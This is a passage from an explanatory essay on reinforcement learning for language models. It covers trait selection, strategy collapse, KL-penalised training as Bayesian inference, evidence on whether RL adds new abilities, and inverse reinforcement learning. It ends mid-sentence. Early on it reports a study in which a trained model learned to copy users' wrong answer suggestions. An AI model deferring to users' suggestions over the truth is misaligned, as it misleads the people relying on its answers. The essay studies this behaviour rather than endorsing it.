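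In their first test, Soubki and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates. The policy was a table with 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts, and all actions for a prompt were equally likely at the start. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward. Each action also either had or lacked a trait that did not affect reward but could be correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, although the rewards were identical in all versions of the test. A trait that no action had could not spread.

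They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Except in a control run, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model received a reward for the correct answer, whatever the user had suggested. After training, the researchers asked the model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, to see whether its answers followed the change.

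When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion. If training included no suggestions, or ones that were right only 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options), changing the suggestion had almost no effect.

I would distinguish this result from the one in the table.

In the table, the trait had no influence on reward, like the foxes' spotted coats. In the arithmetic test, copying a suggestion that was right half the time earned reward twice as often as guessing. Copying therefore caused reward in training, even though it was not part of the reward function. The covariance is positive in both cases, so it does not distinguish a behaviour that causes reward from one that merely accompanies it.

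In a third test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a two-billion-parameter model as it trained on school mathematics problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler components. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so that the transmission term stayed at zero. Features that correlated positively with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change came in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

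The Price estimates closely matched the measured changes in all the tests. In the arithmetic test, the average estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion. In the test of internal features, the correlation between estimates and measurements was 0.98. This agreement is weak evidence about what caused the changes, because the Price equation is true by definition, but it shows that a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the method accounts for a change only after it has happened, since calculating fitness requires the updated model. The stronger finding is that a feature's initial correlation with reward usually indicated which way it would move.

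### Forecasting what will spread

A forecast needs a rule for how fitness will act in future updates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a form of the replicator equation, in which the change in a behaviour's prevalence per batch is proportional to its prevalence times its average advantage. The report fitted a single learning constant to one training run and used it to predict gains in different components of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, which leaves over a third of the variation unexplained. This was still a real test, because the predictions used the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. A behaviour's prevalence at that stage was informative, but it could change dramatically during training.

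Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers had mostly discussed these pressures qualitatively. The team verified the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

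Varied training environments could favour general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a general strategy gains 5% on other behaviours with each update in any environment, while a trick gains 8% with each update in the one environment where it works. After 100 updates in that environment, the general strategy has grown about 130-fold and the trick about 2,200-fold. If we instead spread the 100 updates evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick gets ten updates and grows about 2.2-fold. The general strategy still grows about 130-fold, as long as what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If nothing carries over, the general strategy grows only about 1.6-fold in each environment, less than the trick there.

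### Collapse onto one strategy

Repeated selection should leave the robot with its best grip. Language models trained for a long time on problems with checkable answers sometimes improve and then abruptly get much worse. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) observed this pattern in two model families under five training recipes and attributed it to the loss of alternative strategies.

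They define a strategy as a group of trajectories that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. If training reinforces trajectory j, the log-probability of trajectory i changes by about

η Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the reward signal for j. Kᵢⱼ is positive if the parameter changes that make one trajectory more likely also make the other more likely. The replicator equation has no such coupling, because each type grows according to its own fitness. In a neural network, a successful answer also strengthens related answers that the model never tried. On a set of mathematics problems, the groups defined in this way corresponded to recognisable methods of solution.

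Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained with GRPO, or with the related algorithms DAPO and GSPO, comes to put almost all the probability for a given question on one strategy. The proof assumes that the model stays reasonably accurate, and that the learning rate and answer length satisfy certain conditions. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. They argue that training reduces the number of strategies below this minimum, and accuracy then collapses.

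Only the first step resembles the robot's case. Concentrating on the slow grip raised the robot's success rate, so concentration alone cannot explain a crash in performance, and the second theorem is also needed. The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, gives some support to the full explanation. It prompts the model with several methods for each question and stops any one of them from dominating the updates. This prevented the collapse and improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines. However, another language model supplied the methods, so some of the improvement may come from that model's guidance.

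A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. This gives training a fixed end point, but it does not guarantee varied behaviour. If the reference is the original mix of grips and the rewards are the success rates, the robot would end up gripping slowly 40% of the time for β = 0.4, 93% for β = 0.1 and 99.98% for β = 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that one strategy gets nearly all the probability if its reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

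*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less uniform outcome, in which reinforcement learning could direct different problems to different strategies from the model's earlier training data. Choosing among these strategies sometimes contributed more than improving them. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' first theorem, which concerns each question separately. A model may use one method for almost every attempt at a geometry problem and another for almost every attempt at an algebra problem. Whether selection reduces variety therefore depends on whether we count strategies within a problem or across problems.

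### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process that are both called optimisation. A selection process can try many candidates, score them and keep the best. A control process has only one run, which it must steer towards a result. A thermostat is a controller because it cannot heat the same room through the same evening twice and keep the better result.

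Training the park robot is largely selection, because the learning algorithm can compare thousands of scored attempts. The trained robot is a controller that meets each piece of litter once and acts on input from its camera and gripper. Reward is an input to training, but the trained policy can work without it.

Selection and control can overlap. A robot that simulates ten routes and takes the best-scoring one is a controller that performs selection, and the score could be an estimate of reward or something else, such as the distance to the bin. Training also differs from pure selection, because a gradient step adjusts one network in place rather than comparing many complete networks. Several computations that lead to the same successful action can therefore all gain strength at once.

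Geodesic applies its toy model to such computations. Two cognitive patterns complete the training task equally often, but only one stays reliable in new situations. Because they earn equal reward, the pattern that is more common at the start comes to dominate, as the neck grip did. Runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the reliable pattern behaved well outside the training task.

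## Reinforcement learning of language models as Bayesian updating

Penalizing the KL divergence from the original policy gives repeated selection a fixed end point. For a language model, that end point is the Bayesian posterior with the original model as the prior.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and therefore to each complete answer. The base model learns these probabilities by predicting text. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

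### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives answer x to some prompt, π(x) the probability under the model in training, and r(x) the reward. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(x) ] − β D(π ‖ π₀).

Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside it gives

J(π) = −β E_π[ log π(x) − log( π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) ) ].

The weights π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) are positive but do not sum to one. If we call their sum Z and divide by it, we get a probability distribution,

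π*(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. This policy is Levine's posterior, with the base model as the prior instead of equally likely actions, and β as the temperature.

Suppose the base model checks its work in 1% of its answers to a prompt, and these answers receive a reward 1 higher than the others. The odds of checking start at 1 to 99, and the penalised optimum multiplies them by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and the model checks its work in 7% of its answers. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and it checks in 99.6% of them.

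### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Training is then variational inference, because it adjusts the network's parameters to bring π as close as possible to the posterior, π*.

When a requirement is yes or no, such as never swearing, the posterior contains only the base model's acceptable answers, with their probabilities rescaled. This is the same as conditioning on S = 1. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones gives this result in the limit as β approaches zero. Conditioning suits text because adding a token to an answer has only one possible result. The robot's problem with lucky jumps returns only when the model uses tools or acts in an environment that responds unpredictably.

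Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because of the KL penalty rather than the reward maximisation. Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the single best answer, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They also cite a method that is not reinforcement learning, minimises a different KL divergence, and performs about as well. But training on problems with checkable answers has since produced large gains without a penalty, so their conclusion now looks too strong.

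They also acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The formula for π* partly explains this pattern. If the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the posterior at divergence D has an average reward σ√(2D) above the base model's. However, a training run is not guaranteed to pass through these posteriors.

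The Bayesian reading makes two predictions that we can test. The odds between two equally rewarded answers should stay as they were in the base model. And training should never make a problem harder to solve. If the base model solves it with probability p, the posterior solves it with probability

p exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p exp(1/β) ),

which is at least p for every β.

### Other ways to reach the posterior

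Best-of-n sampling leaves the base model unchanged. We draw n answers and return the one with the highest reward. This is also conditioning, and the event is that an answer beats n − 1 others from the same model. If F(r) is the probability that a random answer scores below r, and there are no ties, Bayes' rule gives

π_n(x) = n π₀(x) F( r(x) )ⁿ⁻¹.

Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so doubling every reward has no effect, whereas under a KL penalty it is equivalent to halving β. Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as probable as before.

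Rejection sampling can match π* exactly. We draw an answer, keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and draw again if we reject it. We can then fine-tune the model on the accepted answers so that we don't have to filter every time. The table shows how much sampling each method needs to give the same result as the penalty in the example.

| Penalty β | Answers that check the work | n needed for best-of-n | Average draws for rejection sampling |
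|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 91 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 540 | 100 |

Rejection sampling is cheaper at low β because it stops at the first accepted answer, while best-of-n has to draw all n.

Both methods score only finished answers, whereas twisted sequential Monte Carlo scores unfinished ones. It builds many answers in parallel, and at intervals it copies the promising ones and drops the others. It scores an unfinished answer by estimating the average of exp(r/β) over all its possible completions, which is Levine's backward message. With enough answers in parallel, the remaining answers approximate the posterior. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) credits Stephen Zhao and colleagues with a 2024 version for language models that learns this estimate.

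### Where the Bayesian reading fails

The KL penalty is often too small to determine where training ends. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, used β = 0.0001. If we take this value literally, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm any realistic prior. NVIDIA also repeatedly replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, which turns each posterior into the next prior and lowers the effective temperature.

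The prior can still matter if training stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain KL distance, and that PPO already limits each update. How far the model moves from the prior then depends largely on the length of training, whereas in the formula β controls it.

The formula also covers answers that the model never samples, but during training the model can learn only from the ones it does sample. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this leaves out the hardest problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, that group of attempts gives no learning signal.

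When a network cannot match the posterior exactly, what it learns depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Training minimises D(π ‖ π*), the direction that let the robot keep to one side of the bench. If the posterior π* splits evenly between two ways to solve a problem and the model uses only one, D(π ‖ π*) is about 0.69 nats, while D(π* ‖ π) is infinite. Reinforcement learning can therefore drop a good method with only a small penalty.

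A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on rewards for one kind of question can change its answers to others. Exact Bayesian updating on mathematics rewards would not change its answers to programming questions. In Karan and Du's experiments, GRPO training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's programming score from 32.9% to 53.7% and lowered Phi-3.5-mini's from 21.3% to 13.4%.

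*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post, describes research in which completely random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models but not of other models. Bayes' rule predicts no systematic improvement from such rewards, because they favour no answer on average and so carry no evidence.

### Evidence that training reweights existing abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model anything new. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For a base model, pass@k is also the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker, which is the highest accuracy that filtering k samples could achieve.

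*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a competition for school students, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

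Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They conclude that the base model limits what such training can achieve.

Their results support reweighting, but not exact Bayesian updating. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Exact Bayesian updating cannot lower either figure, because it never reduces the chance of solving a problem. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although penalizing divergence from the base model should have helped to preserve that model's range.

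Karan and Du tried to get the same improvement without any reward. They sampled answers with probability proportional to π₀(x)^α, with α = 4, which favours answers that the base model already finds likely. This "power distribution" is the optimum under a KL penalty if the reward is log π₀(x) and β = 1/(α − 1). Their sampler repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows with one answer per problem:

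| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% |
| GRPO | 78.5% |

Low-temperature sampling sharpens each choice of token separately, while power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Low-temperature sampling accounts for most of the improvement. Power sampling also beat GRPO when each model had several attempts. It generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but the sequential Monte Carlo method in *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

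Power sampling does less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and found no consistent gain, while GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They also had the base model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of GRPO's gain. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, in imitation of the trained model, reduced its score to 4.5%, so the right choices at those points depended on context.

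One of their results shows that training can change a model far more than a single Bayesian update would. Starting every answer with "Alright" raised the base model's success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success over these problems would make that opening only about a third more common. The trained model consistently opens this way, whereas the base model's openings vary widely. Repeated selection can produce such a change by compounding a small advantage.

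With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, but the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The trained model had evidently learned useful choices but lost some of the base model's variety.

The narrowing also appears in agents that use tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three benchmarks. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the post-trained model gained less than its base model from repeated attempts, up to 128 per task. The table shows the results for gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

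| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

An exact filter could increase the values in the first row, but not those in the last. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, which can include other kinds of fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a simple prompt and more lenient rules for using tools. Without these, the base models did much worse on two of the benchmarks.

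### Evidence of new abilities

Reinforcement learning can in principle produce abilities that a model did not start with. A commenter on the forum post points out that AlphaZero started with no knowledge of how to play well and reached superhuman strength at board games. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning of language models involves enough exploration to do something similar.

NVIDIA's prolonged training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These are gains in pass@1, which reweighting could also produce. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a related study, ProRL, as arguing that long training lets a model solve some problems that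 the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' own experiment gives clearer evidence, because they knew everything their model had learned beforehand. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, such as by replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The hard problems took too many single steps to fit within this limit, so the model had to find shortcuts that combined several steps. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

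The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also earn it. GRPO still came to favour valid shortcuts and reused them. Fine-tuning on successful answers improved faster at first, but then stalled, and many invalid steps remained. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's comparison of successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are common among the failures. Exact conditioning on success would also discourage these steps, so the difference probably comes from learning from limited samples.

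They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it to remove one gate at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for this method, with 16 attempts each, while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits. These problems were hard because of the length limit. The starting model could already carry out the individual steps, and GRPO taught it to combine them.

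The starting distribution still mattered. The shortcuts did not develop reliably when the small model's earlier training contained just as many simplifying steps but fewer in a row.

Cai and colleagues tried to get past the limits of exploration by using solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond what the model being trained could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions, and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. In Bayesian terms, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions changed the prior, making correct solutions likely enough to be sampled and selected by reward.

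### What follows for reward as a filter

The newest results suggest that each side describes part of the same process. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, a model newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% that the base model could solve, so a small net change can hide larger gains and losses. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can extend a model's range but makes it forget easier ones. According to the paper, this forgetting hides the progress in heavily trained subjects, while pass@k can rise in other subjects where the model forgets little.

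Coverage need not fall. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activity were no better at detecting reasoning mistakes at the end of training than at the start. Of these results, this one best fits an exact filter. If training usually worked this way, we could find the candidates for a trained model's behaviour by sampling its base model many times, and use the reward to tell which of them had become common.

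When coverage falls, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, training has removed behaviour that a filter would have kept. A behaviour's absence from the trained model then doesn't show that it scored badly. It may have been equally good but rarer at the start, or lost as a side effect of training on other problems. This matters when we try to infer from a trained model which behaviours were rewarded.

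New abilities also limit the filter reading, because the base model's answers don't include everything that training might produce. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. Training can amplify complete solutions that the model already produces. If the model can only carry out the separate steps, the outcome depends on whether a complete solution ever appears in the samples.

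Qu tested this with three small models on artificial tasks. Some models performed every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to produce substantial gains. Checking a base model for complete behaviours can therefore miss behaviours that training will build from parts the model already has, especially when training has many rounds to find the first success.

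## Inferring what an agent optimises from its behaviour

So far we have started from a reward and worked out the behaviour. Someone studying a trained agent often has to do the reverse, because they can watch what it does but don't know what reward would explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that reward. In Levine's model, the observer assumes that O = 1 at every step of the recorded trajectories, although the recordings contain no evidence that the steps were optimal. The observer then learns the function p(O = 1 | s, a), whose logarithm is the reward.

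Knowing what an agent optimises can help predict what it will do when circumstances change. Copying its behaviour is simpler but gives little guidance in new circumstances. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars heavily, so its records contain few examples of how people respond to a lower tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how economists inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of cutting it.

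### Matching features

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. The observer first chooses features, which are numbers that describe a trajectory, such as how often it crosses grass. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ · f(τ), and the weights θ are unknown. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of a demonstration is

p(τ | θ) = exp( θ · f(τ) ) / Z(θ),

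where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all feasible trajectories. Taking the logarithm, averaging over the demonstrations and differentiating gives

gradient = (average features observed) − (average features expected under θ).

If the demonstrator crosses the grass less often than the current weights predict, the observer lowers the weight on grass. The likelihood is highest when the observed and expected features match.

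Suppose we watch the park robot carry litter to the bin 100 times. It keeps to the path 70 times, crosses only the grass 26 times, and crosses both the grass and the flower bed 4 times. It therefore steps on the grass in 30% of its trips and in the flower bed in 4%. The table shows the fit from equal weights, after one gradient step of size 1, and at the end.

| Weight on grass | Weight on flower bed | Predicted trips over grass | Predicted trips through flower bed |
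|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| −0.37 | −0.29 | 55% | 23% |
| −0.99 | −1.87 | 30% | 4% |

The robot's true penalties were 1 and 2, and the remaining error comes from the small number of trips.

We can derive the same exponential formula without an optimality variable. Many policies match the observed average features, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random of them because that choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. Solving this problem gives the formula, with θ as the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match.

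In longer tasks, the observer solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computes how often the resulting policy encounters each feature, adjusts the weights and repeats. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. A much larger version, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, improved the quality of Google Maps' recommended routes by 16–24%.

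Randomness in the environment causes the same problem here as in planning. At the stream, a sensible robot jumps only 0.25% of the time. An observer who models it by plain conditioning expects it to jump at least 67% of the time, however large the penalty for falling in, so the observer cannot explain the robot's caution with any penalty. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the policy's randomness, not the environment's. With this correction, the observer recovers the true penalty of 10.

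### Rewards that fit equally well

Even a perfect record of behaviour leaves the reward uncertain. One reason is potential-based shaping, which changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Φ(s′) ] − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, assigns any number we like to each state. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every course of action from that state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

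For example, suppose the robot is either on the path or on the grass, and can stay or cross over at each step. It earns 1 for each step that starts on the path and 0 for each that starts on the grass. The discount factor is 0.9, and we give the grass a potential of 10 and the path a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 1 | 1 |
| Path to grass | 1 | 10 |
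| Stay on the grass | 0 | −1 |
| Grass to path | 0 | −10 |

The best policy under either reward is to return to the path and stay there, even though the shaped reward seems to favour the grass by rewarding the robot for stepping onto it and penalising it for leaving. Under both rewards, staying on the path for ever is worth 10, while moving to the grass and staying there is worth 1.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given soft policy. If every action has some probability, then for any function v of the states there is exactly one reward,

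r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ],

that produces the policy π at temperature α and has v as its soft value function. The two-state park has four rewards to find, and the policy supplies only two independent numbers, one probability for each state. Two numbers therefore remain free.

The observer must know the temperature to use the formula, because choices reveal only the ratio of reward to temperature. If the agent always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals even less about the reward, since a constant reward makes every action optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

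Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a fence now keeps the robot on the path even when it tries to cross. Under the original reward, staying on the path and trying to cross both earn 1, so the robot has no preference between them. Under the shaped reward, pushing at the fence earns 10 every time, and the robot never incurs the penalty for leaving the grass. The two rewards predict different behaviour because the observer who fitted the shaped reward built the old dynamics into it. If the shaping term depended on the state the robot reached, the robot would get no bonus for pushing at the fence, because it could not reach the grass.

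A method called AIRL tries to learn the shaping term separately and discard it. In one test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A policy trained to imitate the original gait failed completely, but the robot could use AIRL's reward to learn a new way to crawl. The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state.

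The fence could also be used to test which reward the robot has. At a temperature of 1, a robot with the original reward would push at it half the time, and one with the shaped reward would push almost always. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why: a false reward remains possible only if shaping terms can account for it in both environments. In practice, the observer must also be sure that the reward is the same in both.

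*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other kinds of data, including comparisons between trajectories. Even infinite data can leave several rewards that fit equally well. Skalse and colleagues propose choosing a data source to suit the intended use, because an ambiguity matters only if it affects that use. For example, someone can ignore shaping when retraining the robot for the same park, but not when predicting what it will do at the fence.

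### Goals and ways of pursuing them

All of this assumes that we know how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any function from rewards to policies, so it includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer then has to infer both the planner and the reward from one policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

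Three of the pairs that always fit are especially simple:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the smallest

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't exclude these pairs by preferring simple explanations, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above add only a few lines of code to the policy. A realistic account of a person needs much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner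 also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

The proof depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture. The result is still more troubling than shaping, because watching the agent in more environments may not help if a strange enough planner can account for its behaviour in all of them. The choice of pair makes no difference for predicting the agent itself, but it matters when we give the inferred reward to a more competent agent, which might then pursue the opposite of what the first one wanted.

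People often agree when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. An observer of a neural network can also examine its internal computations, which might show how it plans.

### Mistaken beliefs

An agent may also plan well but be wrong about the world. Suppose three robots each have a penalty of 10 for falling into the stream. The first knows that only 10% of jumps succeed and chooses sensibly. The second also knows this but plans by plain conditioning on success. The third wrongly believes that 90% of jumps succeed. The table shows the penalty an observer would infer for each robot by assuming that it knows the odds and chooses sensibly.

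| Robot | Jumps | Inferred penalty for falling in |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds and chooses sensibly | 0.25% | 10 |
| Plans by conditioning on success | 67% | 2.6 |
| Believes that 90% of jumps succeed | 88% | 1.1 |

The observer would conclude that the last robot hardly minds getting wet.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this by first learning the agent's beliefs about how its actions affect the world. They watch it on tasks with known rewards and look for the dynamics under which its actions would make sense. They need several tasks with different goals, because on a single task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the agent did. The learned beliefs can then help infer the reward in a new task.

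In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from agents with mistaken beliefs, while the two-stage method, which learns the beliefs first, recovered accurate ones. Learning both at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis as theoretical support for this last result.

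They also ran a study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The dynamics that best explained the players' actions ran more slowly than the real game. Reddy and colleagues then used these dynamics to infer where each player expected the craft to go next, and had the computer choose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

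The Lunar Lander study tested whether the inferred beliefs were useful, not whether the method could recover a player's reward. It compared assisted play only with unassisted play, and the craft moved 30% more slowly on average with assistance, so some of the improvement may have come from the slower craft making the game easier. The evidence that mistaken beliefs lead to wrong inferred rewards comes from the simulation, where the researchers knew the true reward.

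Economists have used the same approach in professional tennis. They assumed that servers want only to win the game, which let them infer from the players' choices how the players believed the direction of a serve affects their chances. If they had assumed the players' beliefs instead, they could have inferred the reward from the same choices.

### Goals that change

The methods so far also assume that the reward stays the same. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) allows an agent to switch between several rewards. The method, PRISM, uses a small neural network to estimate which reward the agent is following at each step, given its history. PRISM alternates between assigning steps to rewards and refitting each reward to its steps, which is another form of expectation-maximisation.

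PRISM was first tested on a simulated agent that became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. It recovered both the agent's goals and the build-up to each switch between them. The next test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze in the dark for seven hours and could drink at most once every 90 seconds. With three rewards, PRISM found patterns that looked like seeking water, returning home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than SWIRL, an earlier method for inferring goals that switch, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, PRISM separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling without labels.

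Better predictions are good evidence that the mice's behaviour changes with their history, but they don't show that a mouse has three separate goals. Sheng and colleagues chose the number of rewards, partly because adding more made little difference to the predictions. A single reward for relieving thirst could also make a mouse's behaviour switch if the state included how thirsty the mouse was. So whether a switch counts as a change of goal or only of circumstances depends on what the observer includes in the state.

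### Working backwards from a language model

For a language model trained with a KL penalty, we can rearrange the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

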